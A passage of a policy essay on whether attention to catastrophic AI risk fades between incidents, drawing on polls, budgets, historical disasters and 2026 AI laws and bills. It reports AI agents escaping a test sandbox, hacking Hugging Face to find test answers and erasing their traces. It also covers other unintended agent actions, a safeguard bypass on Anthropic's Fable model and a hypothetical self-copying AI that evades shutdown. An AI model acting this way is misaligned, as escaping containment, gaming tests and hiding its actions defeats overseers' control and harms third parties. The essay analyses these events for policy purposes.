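But CAISI's work did change. In March 2026 its listed focus areas included spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI and tracking competition with China, as well as secure deployment (NIST, 2026). Peters and Hogwood's warning against relying on budgets alone applies here, because the same $10 million can pay for testing dangerous models or for promoting exports.

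The White House already wanted to give the centre more money before the summer of 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation from June, shows a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories as a whole by 14 per cent. American technological dominance is the first reason listed in the request, which also mentions tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. A government can pay for safety testing without making safety its main aim. Such funding might last longer because it doesn't depend on fear of a disaster, but the government could just as easily move it to other work.

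### What people told pollsters

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The most useful series comes from YouGov, which asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The later figures come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and YouGov (2025).

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
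|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The later samples were much smaller, with a margin of error of about 4 points in June 2025. The ten-point fall by the end of 2024 is too large to be due to chance alone. The six-point rise in 2025 is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but the share of Americans expecting AI to harm society also rose, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. So the public seems to have grown more worried in the same months that national governments turned away from safety.

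The half-life of the 2023 surge can't be calculated from these figures, because none of them measures attention before ChatGPT.

Voters who worried about AI also rarely made it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So about a third of those who prioritised AI expected extinction, hardly more than among voters in general. Most of them must have had other reasons, perhaps their jobs. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac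 University Poll, 2026).

Other measures track attention to catastrophic risk less closely. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 AI-related state laws in the United States in 2023 and 131 in 2024, but many dealt with matters such as faked images. Counts of hearings and news stories also include those about data centres, share prices and new products.

Company spending on safety is even harder to track, because each company decides what counts as safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff told Fortune that the team had never received close to that share. Foundations publish their grants, but one grant may cover several years, and the total depends on which projects count as safety.

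### Why did governments lose interest in 2025?

Politics explains part of the change. New American officials cancelled Biden's order and gave CAISI its new priorities. But Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed California's bill before the presidential election. Britain also renamed its institute without a change of government, though ministers may have wanted to please Washington.

Commercial rivalry was growing too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at far lower cost. Governments also used the Paris summit to announce investments. But rivalry alone can't explain the timing, because it was at least as strong in 2026, when attention surged. By then roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market was tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

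Attention may also have fallen because no disaster had occurred. The YouGov figures for 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation well, since worry fell during a quiet period and most of the fall came before the change of administration. But the explanation fits 2025 badly, because worry rose again without a serious incident and two large states passed safety laws.

Timing can therefore rule out any one of these as the whole cause, but it can't show how much each contributed, because Trump's return, DeepSeek's model and the Paris summit all came within a month. The best available comparison is between the two institutes. Both countries faced the same foreign competition and neither had a disaster, but only the United States changed its government, and its institute moved much further towards promoting industry. This suggests that politics had a considerable effect on what the institutes did, although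 two is a very small sample.

### The surge of 2026

Attention was rising again by the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a mechanism to coordinate a worldwide pause. The Trump administration, which had opposed most regulation, restricted the release of some of the most capable models in June and July.

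On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents had been looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that the company had paused training.

A week later, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list posted online (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of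 OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Signing therefore required little of the companies, and by itself it is evidence of stated concern rather than institutional attention. A pause is better evidence of attention because it gives competitors time they can exploit.

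In August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot". It reported that the company had delayed some of its most advanced training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. On 18 August OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Its public statements don't make clear how much this pause overlapped with the one Altman had described in July.

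Alarm peaked in September, seven weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI released a much more capable model, its chief scientist wrote that no company had solved safety well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest at what he called a race. Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that warnings like these dominated world news for a week. Kahn says people were readier to listen because of earlier coverage of the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, and because of their own experience using AI agents. If that is right, some of the breach's effect was delayed.

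Companies and governments then took differing positions on slowing AI development. Altman said he favoured a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work permanently at Anthropic's offices. The sponsors of three state safety laws urged the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing development, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026). But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still oppose rules that would bind it, so its lobbying is worth watching alongside its statements.

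### Where the public stood by the autumn

By late September, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, according to an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 people reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). That month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. These polls show that concern was widespread after the incident, but not how much the incident had raised it, because none includes a comparable result from just before July.

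Worry about extinction appears to have become partisan since 2023. That year, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In another YouGov poll that month, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

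The parties agree on policy more than this gap implies. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Still, the history of pandemic funding shows that when a risk becomes associated with one party, support can depend as much on who wins the next election as on how long ago the last incident was.

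### Are people getting used to AI incidents?

People who hear about one incident after another may respond less each time, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. The months since July are an early test of this, because companies kept disclosing new incidents. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

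| Response | After the July disclosure | After later incidents and disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | Still substantial five weeks later | Intense in September, unclear after October |
| Official action | Little new binding action in the first weeks | More British money; federal proposals in the United States |
| Company action | OpenAI pauses or delays some training | OpenAI pauses again; Anthropic restricts its tests |

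The companies' responses do not look weaker. OpenAI said in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That event was milder than the July breach. Anthropic called the effects of its own incidents minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

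Official action grew over the same period. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. This would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by 45 per cent if spread over four. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to growing concern after security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the announcement was part of an annual budget, so its date is weak evidence of how quickly ministers reacted. By early December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

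The evidence on news coverage is the weakest. Reporters were still following the July breach on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). But individual articles can't show whether the October disclosures got less coverage than the July one. Showing that would require counting stories over the whole period, with those about incidents counted separately from other AI news.

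Even a careful count would be hard to interpret, because the incidents differed. OpenAI released a stronger model in September, and an incident involving more capable AI could reasonably cause more alarm. By the autumn, the companies also had other reasons to look careful, because regulators were watching and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. They might have responded less to the same incidents in a calmer year.

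People also disagreed about what the first incident meant. Hugging Face said its staff had detected and stopped the intrusion, which makes the defences sound effective. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the agents had already got everything they wanted. He also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the limited harm as reassuring, comparing this to deciding that a hurricane won't be serious because the first cloud brought only light rain. The analogy works if AI incidents will get worse as models improve, which is the point in dispute. But a mild incident with today's models is poor evidence about the harm more capable ones could do.

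The test also covers only about four and a half months, from OpenAI's disclosure to early December. If attention to AI faded with a half-life of four years, about the rate for flood insurance in Gallagher's study, 94 per cent of the surge would remain at the end of that period. Even with a half-life of one year, 77 per cent would remain. Slow decay would be almost impossible to detect so soon, especially while new incidents kept raising new alarm.

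## What does this evidence predict for AI safety spending in quiet years?

If serious AI incidents stopped at the end of 2026, much of the extra effort they prompted would probably fade, starting with whatever is easiest to stop. Households that buy insurance after a flood drop it within roughly three to nine years. Coal mines that become safer after a fatal accident lose those gains in about five years. Rules erode more slowly, as South Florida's building code did over three decades.

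These records suggest a different forecast for each kind of attention.

| Kind of attention | Closest evidence | Forecast without another serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary measures, such as pauses and extra monitoring | Firms near hurricanes; coal mines | Half of the surge gone in one to four years |
| Government budgets and staff | The WHO's budget; American health emergency grants | Half of the surge gone in four to 16 years |
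| Laws | State referendums; building codes | Still in force in 2030, with weaker enforcement or more exemptions |

Each range is based on only one or two cases. For budgets, the four-year figure comes from the WHO and the 16-year figure from the American grants.

### How companies and governments differ from households

Companies may forget faster than homeowners. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied American firms that were close to a hurricane's path but escaped damage. Compared with firms farther away, these firms increased their cash reserves by 1.1 per cent of total assets, or about $15 million on average. The reserves grew for a year, then returned to normal within about 21 months of the storm. At the peak, the firms were also 62 per cent more likely than usual to mention hurricane risk in their official filings, but this effect was gone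 after two years.

Managers learned almost nothing new from the storms, because one hurricane doesn't make another more likely. Dessaint and Matray consider the extra cash a mistake. A firm hit by a hurricane loses $14 million on average, and these firms had only a 6 per cent chance of being next. Holding a reserve as large as the possible loss isn't obviously foolish, but Dessaint and Matray also found that investors put a lower value on the extra cash.

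These firms resemble AI companies that watch a competitor's incident, but spare cash is unusually easy to give up. A company that has rebuilt its test environment or hired a safety team can't undo those changes as quickly, so the forecast for companies extends to four years.

Outside pressure affects how long a company's effort lasts. UT Austin lists tension with investors among the reasons drug companies forget serious errors, and says that the media, lobbyists and government agencies push companies to remember them. But Becker's Hospital Review notes that this pressure eases once the public moves on, so it may be weakest when companies most need it.

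Government commitments can last for decades. *How long do policy changes matter?* examined more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. States where a proposal barely passed should otherwise resemble those where it barely failed, so later differences between them probably come from the vote. Passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. But officials may not enforce a policy that remains in force. Dade County's building code stayed in force while the county's board and inspectors weakened it.

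### Two illustrative models

The models below are illustrations, not estimates. Their four-year half-life comes from flood insurance, and nobody has measured the half-life of attention to AI or how fast the hazard grows.

In the first model, attention surges once and then fades while the hazard doubles every year. After *t* years, the ratio of the hazard to the surge has grown by a factor of

2^*t* / 2^(−*t*/4) = 2^(1.25*t*)

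After two years, the hazard is four times as large and the surge in attention has shrunk to 71 per cent of its original size, so the ratio of hazard to attention is 5.7 times its starting value. Most of that increase comes from the growing hazard. The ratio would still be four times its starting value if attention didn't fade at all, but only 1.4 times if the hazard stayed constant. When a hazard grows this fast, slowing the decline in attention helps much less than making attention grow.

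The ratio excludes what an institution was already spending before the surge. If the surge had doubled its total spending, the hazard would grow 4.7-fold relative to that total. In the model, protection is also proportional to spending, but one good safety technique could achieve more than years of larger budgets.

In the second model, an incident happens every six months. Between incidents, attention keeps 2^(−0.5/4), or 91.7 per cent, of its size. If every incident adds the same amount, attention eventually settles at

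1 / (1 − 0.917) ≈ 12

times the effect of one incident, measured just after each new one. But people may get used to incidents. Suppose each one moves them only 70 per cent as much as the last. Even if none of the effect ever faded, the total would stay below 3.4 times the first effect, because 1 / (1 − 0.7) is 3.33. With fading, attention peaks after two years and then falls, although the incidents continue.

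| Years since the first incident | Every incident has the same effect | Each has 70% of the last one's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

Incidents would have to keep getting worse to make up for habituation. If people respond in proportion to an incident's seriousness, each incident would have to be 43 per cent more serious than the last, so seriousness would have to double every year.

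The evidence on habituation is mixed. The firms that Dessaint and Matray studied built up cash after their first and second nearby hurricanes but not after later ones. But Gallagher found that a second flood raised insurance purchases as much as the first. The firms had escaped damage, unlike the flooded towns, so perhaps people get used mainly to disasters that happen to someone else. If so, an AI company might keep responding to its own incidents but gradually stop responding to its competitors'.

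### Where AI differs from floods and storms

A record without disasters is much less reassuring when the hazard is growing. If the hazard doubles every year, the coming year carries about as much risk as all the earlier years combined, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent next year, and was 5 per cent this year, 2.5 per cent last year and so on. The chance of getting through all the years so far without a disaster was then about 90 per cent, so a clean record is only weak evidence that 10 per cent is too high. Better safeguards could keep the hazard from growing this fast, but the record of weaker models can't show whether they have.

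Competition also discourages caution, because an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A homeowner doesn't fall behind her neighbours by keeping her flood insurance. Stuart Russell says in Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that the heads of the largest AI companies understand the danger but are caught in an arms race. He says in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* that chief executives have told him privately they wish they could stop.

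In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). A company would lose less by slowing down if every other company did too. But agreements to slow down together take time to negotiate, and a quiet period would give each company a reason to question whether it still needed one.

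AI safeguards may act like levees by allowing wider use of a model, and the more people use it, the more harm a failure can do. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable and the related Mythos model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). Safeguards are meant to let people use a model safely, so wider use isn't evidence of carelessness.

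Pressure from customers and insurers could also help sustain safety spending. Customers can leave an AI company they no longer trust. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the security researcher Jake Williams asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of its controls. Insurers can charge more after a lapse without waiting for a disaster, as the nuclear industry's mutual insurer does. Both pressures work only if customers and insurers can tell a careful company from a careless one.

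Frequent small failures may help more, because they give people something to stay wary about, but only if people outside the company hear about them. Google announced in September 2026 that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May, Millar reports. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws, so the public learned about it because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, at least five days after the attack ended. A period can therefore look quiet because companies failed to notice incidents or kept them secret.

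### Do governments need a disaster before they act?

Much of the disagreement about AI warning shots comes from how people define them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern complains that the term is circular in practice, because people promise to take a risk seriously after an event that convinces them to take it seriously. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes a standard that a survey could check, which is that more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. This still defines the event by its effect. Defining a warning shot by the harm it does leaves open whether people will respond to it.

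Evidence short of a disaster may not persuade sceptics anyway. The same essay describes a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The finding that would have narrowed their disagreement most was that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but even that would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Kahn and Forlini report that some AI security experts expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Russell told NDTV that it would take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. Three Mile Island was much milder but still led American nuclear companies to start inspecting one another. If something like Three Mile Island is enough, governments could act on AI before it kills many people.

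Institutions sometimes act without a disaster. Governments limited CFCs and began searching for asteroids without one, and the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 before they had caused one. But in most of the earlier successes, the people who could have blocked the precaution had little to lose, whereas lasting limits on the most capable AI models would cost powerful companies a great deal. By late September, governments had responded to the year's AI incidents mostly by debating, drafting and waiting, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They may still impose the strictest rules only after a disaster.

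### Do early warnings wake people up or dull them?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls it a myth that warning shots will win the argument for AI safety. She expects people to be confused by most such events, blame them on something else or come to accept them. She imagines an AI killing several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the real cause. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only if people already believe that such an event would show that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly when it happens and know what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to do most of their work before the event.

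Two historical cases give Elmore's theory some support. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before Congress when thalidomide became news in 1962. NASA had proposed a network of telescopes before the comet struck Jupiter. But the theory is hard to test, because whenever a warning fails, someone can say that people weren't ready for it.

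People can also blame AI for things it didn't do. On 13 November 2026, American authorities grounded flights across the country for longer than at any time since the attacks of September 2001. In *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, Greenwood (2026) argues that AI was probably not the direct cause and that the public doesn't believe this. This mistake is the reverse of the one in Elmore's hospital example. Wrongly blaming AI might raise concern for a while, but if investigators clear AI, people could find the next real warning less believable.

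People may agree about the cause and still disagree about the lesson. Eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real problem was self-serving hype, which was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that early warnings can make later ones less effective. They say the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. People then get used to ignoring that alarm, even when the technology has improved. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient.

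*Will there be warning shots?* argues that even a clear disaster probably wouldn't teach people the right lesson. According to the paper, an AI clumsy enough to cause a limited disaster would be much weaker than the superintelligence it warns about, so companies could blame the disaster on criminals or on the AI's stupidity. The paper also points out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 because its engineers could trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials, but AI developers usually can't explain why a model misbehaved, and attention alone would not solve that problem.

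Events since late 2025 partly fit their view. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists several incidents that drew little official reaction. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Over the following three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.

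But the Hugging Face breach came later and drew a much stronger reaction. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. If earlier incidents had made people stop paying attention, this one should have drawn little notice. The essay suggests that it got attention partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered, whereas Anthropic had mentioned an earlier escape by its Mythos model deep in a 244-page document. The breach was also more serious in some ways, since OpenAI's models found and used a previously unknown software flaw.

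Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the breach might not bring regulation by itself, but that it added to the alarm Mythos had caused a few months earlier. If so, warnings can build on one another, though people may still get used to them later. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) describes disruptions to important online services as almost daily news, but the question in its title suggests that people are not yet fully used to them.

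Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out that a small disaster could lead to strict rules. They compare this to the invasion of Iraq, when officials who already wanted to topple the Iraqi government used the largely unrelated attacks of September 2001 to do it. They agree with Elmore that a small disaster would help only if people had prepared for it.

### Would leaders treat AI like a war?

The 2026 essay *Warning shots: a theory* argues that people are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it was unlikely to kill them. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understand this should take the risk as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. The essay's best example is nuclear weapons, which governments took very seriously before anyone had detonated one.

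That example shows that leaders can act on a theory, but their first action was to build the bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union didn't agree to limit nuclear tests until 1963, 18 years after the first explosion and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who treated AI like a war might also try to win it. The US Treasury secretary was already arguing in 2026 that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

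Personal danger also doesn't guarantee lasting attention. COVID-19 put Donald Trump in hospital in October 2020, and American spending on pandemic prevention still faded within a few years. But he recovered, and a threat that no leader could survive might have a stronger effect. Asteroids could pose such a threat, yet NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on finding them in 2009. The essay's defenders could fairly reply that a large impact is extremely unlikely in any one lifetime. Their argument would then depend on leaders believing that an AI catastrophe is both deadly and fairly likely, and they would still need to explain how leaders would come to believe that without a warning.

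### What would count against each view by 2030?

| View | Evidence against it by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Attention to AI fades as it does for other hazards | Companies' safety staff and spending hold steady or grow through at least two years without a serious incident |
| Governments impose strict rules only after a disaster | The United States or China passes and enforces limits on training or releasing frontier AI with no AI disaster first |
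| Warnings work only if people have prepared for them (Elmore) | An incident quickly leads to strict rules in a country with little earlier campaigning or drafting |
| Early signs dull concern (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Incidents about as serious as the Hugging Face breach keep getting at least as strong a response |
| Leaders who see the danger will treat AI like a war (*Warning shots: a theory*) | Heads of government accept that AI could kill everyone but commit little money or authority to preventing it |

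Some of these tests may never take place. The first needs a quiet period, and companies were still disclosing incidents every few weeks in autumn 2026. A disaster before 2030 would end the second early. The fourth needs incidents of similar severity, which may be rare if models keep getting more capable. Agreeing now on what counts as a serious incident would also help, because anyone who decides afterwards can choose a definition that fits their view.

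## Which lasting safeguards exist for AI, and what is missing?

In December 2026, most AI safeguards lasted only as long as somebody chose to keep them. Three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable models, but these laws mostly required companies to describe their precautions and report very serious incidents. The British and American institutes that test models had no basis in statute, and companies could rewrite their own safety rules. The table applies the six-item checklist drawn from dikes, aviation and nuclear power.

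| Feature | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable legal duty | Deadlines for reporting serious incidents | A legal limit on risk, like the Dutch one for floods |
| Money outside the yearly budget contest | New York's AI office belongs to a department that charges the firms it regulates | Any such income for the British and American institutes |
| Scheduled retesting | Large developers in California must review their safety frameworks every year | A regular outside test that a company can fail |
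| Evidence other than disasters | Companies publish some incidents and let some researchers in | A duty to report near misses |
| Independence from the regulated | The EU's AI Office can open investigations | Guaranteed access for outside evaluators |
| Someone who pays for lapses | Fines in California, New York and the EU | Compulsory insurance, and clear liability for what AI agents do |

### Deadlines for incidents that haven't happened

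*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls the sponsors' laws in California, New York and Illinois the three strongest in the country. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, they define such incidents in essentially the same way but allow only 72 hours for reporting.

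The definition of a critical incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. California's law lists four kinds, and three of them require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with similar thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

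The Hugging Face breach comes closest to the fourth kind, because the agents tried to erase traces of what they had done. But California's attorney general would have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Most incidents fall further short. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. A similar breach of an American agency would probably not have triggered a reporting deadline under any of the three state laws.

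The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies also control much of what they can be fined for. A company breaks California's law if it fails to follow its own framework, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to publish such frameworks, so this weakness could spread.

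The EU's AI Act allows larger fines than California does. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, but these postponements don't cover the general-purpose models.

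OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have had to report it. The Act's definition of a reportable incident covers death, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious damage to property. The Commission interprets the definition to include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed is stricter and requires them to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

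Both systems set dates for reviewing their rules. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend every year whether to update the law's main definitions, and the Commission must review the whole AI Act by August 2029. These dates give officials a reason to revisit the law even if nothing has gone wrong, though nobody has to act on what they find.

### Two institutes without a statute

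Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and could merge or close it the same way. Its American counterpart, CAISI, began under a 2023 executive order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI survived when President Trump cancelled that order, but it depends on Congress for funding each year, and the Commerce Department can change its priorities at any time, as it did in 2025.

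A draft federal bill released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI a statute and funding. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director. The official who promotes American industry would therefore have chosen the person who tests its products. A statute would still have made CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a working institute, as the nearly empty White House pandemic office shows.

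Capacity may matter more than legal status. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can test the models. If five developers each released four major models a year, CAISI's $10 million would come to $500,000 per model, even if it did nothing else. CAISI could then delay every release or approve most of them with little testing, and companies would press for quick approval.

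### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests the models | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Democratic |
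| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model is released | Independent verification organisations | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Models must meet standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Two Democrats and a Republican |

When products can't be sold without approval, neglecting the regulator delays them, so companies have a reason to want it properly staffed even in quiet years. In 1992, for example, American drug companies agreed to pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because slow reviews were costing them sales. A power to block lacks this advantage, because the regulator has to notice a dangerous model and stop it, so neglecting the regulator lets models through.

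The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in other ways, because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability provision would fill a gap. The main US law against hacking requires proof of intent, and Fischer and Presta note that nobody clearly meets that requirement when an AI system acts by itself. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

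Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If attention to AI has a half-life of four years, 77 per cent of the present surge would remain by then, but only 35 per cent would if the half-life is one year. Companies that opposed the rules could use those 18 months to seek a postponement, much as governments put off the hardest part of the pandemic agreement.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer. The Great American AI Act contained a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, still aimed for uniform national standards (Ripon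 Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Keeping state laws means more paperwork for companies, but California could keep enforcing its own law if a future administration lost interest in the federal one.

The chances of passage are hard to judge. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026 and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

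In the meantime, the White House relies on its Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September. They promised four layers of controls and audits. Hashim and colleagues report that officials then gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The agreement was quicker than legislation, but the next president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

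### Rules that companies write for themselves

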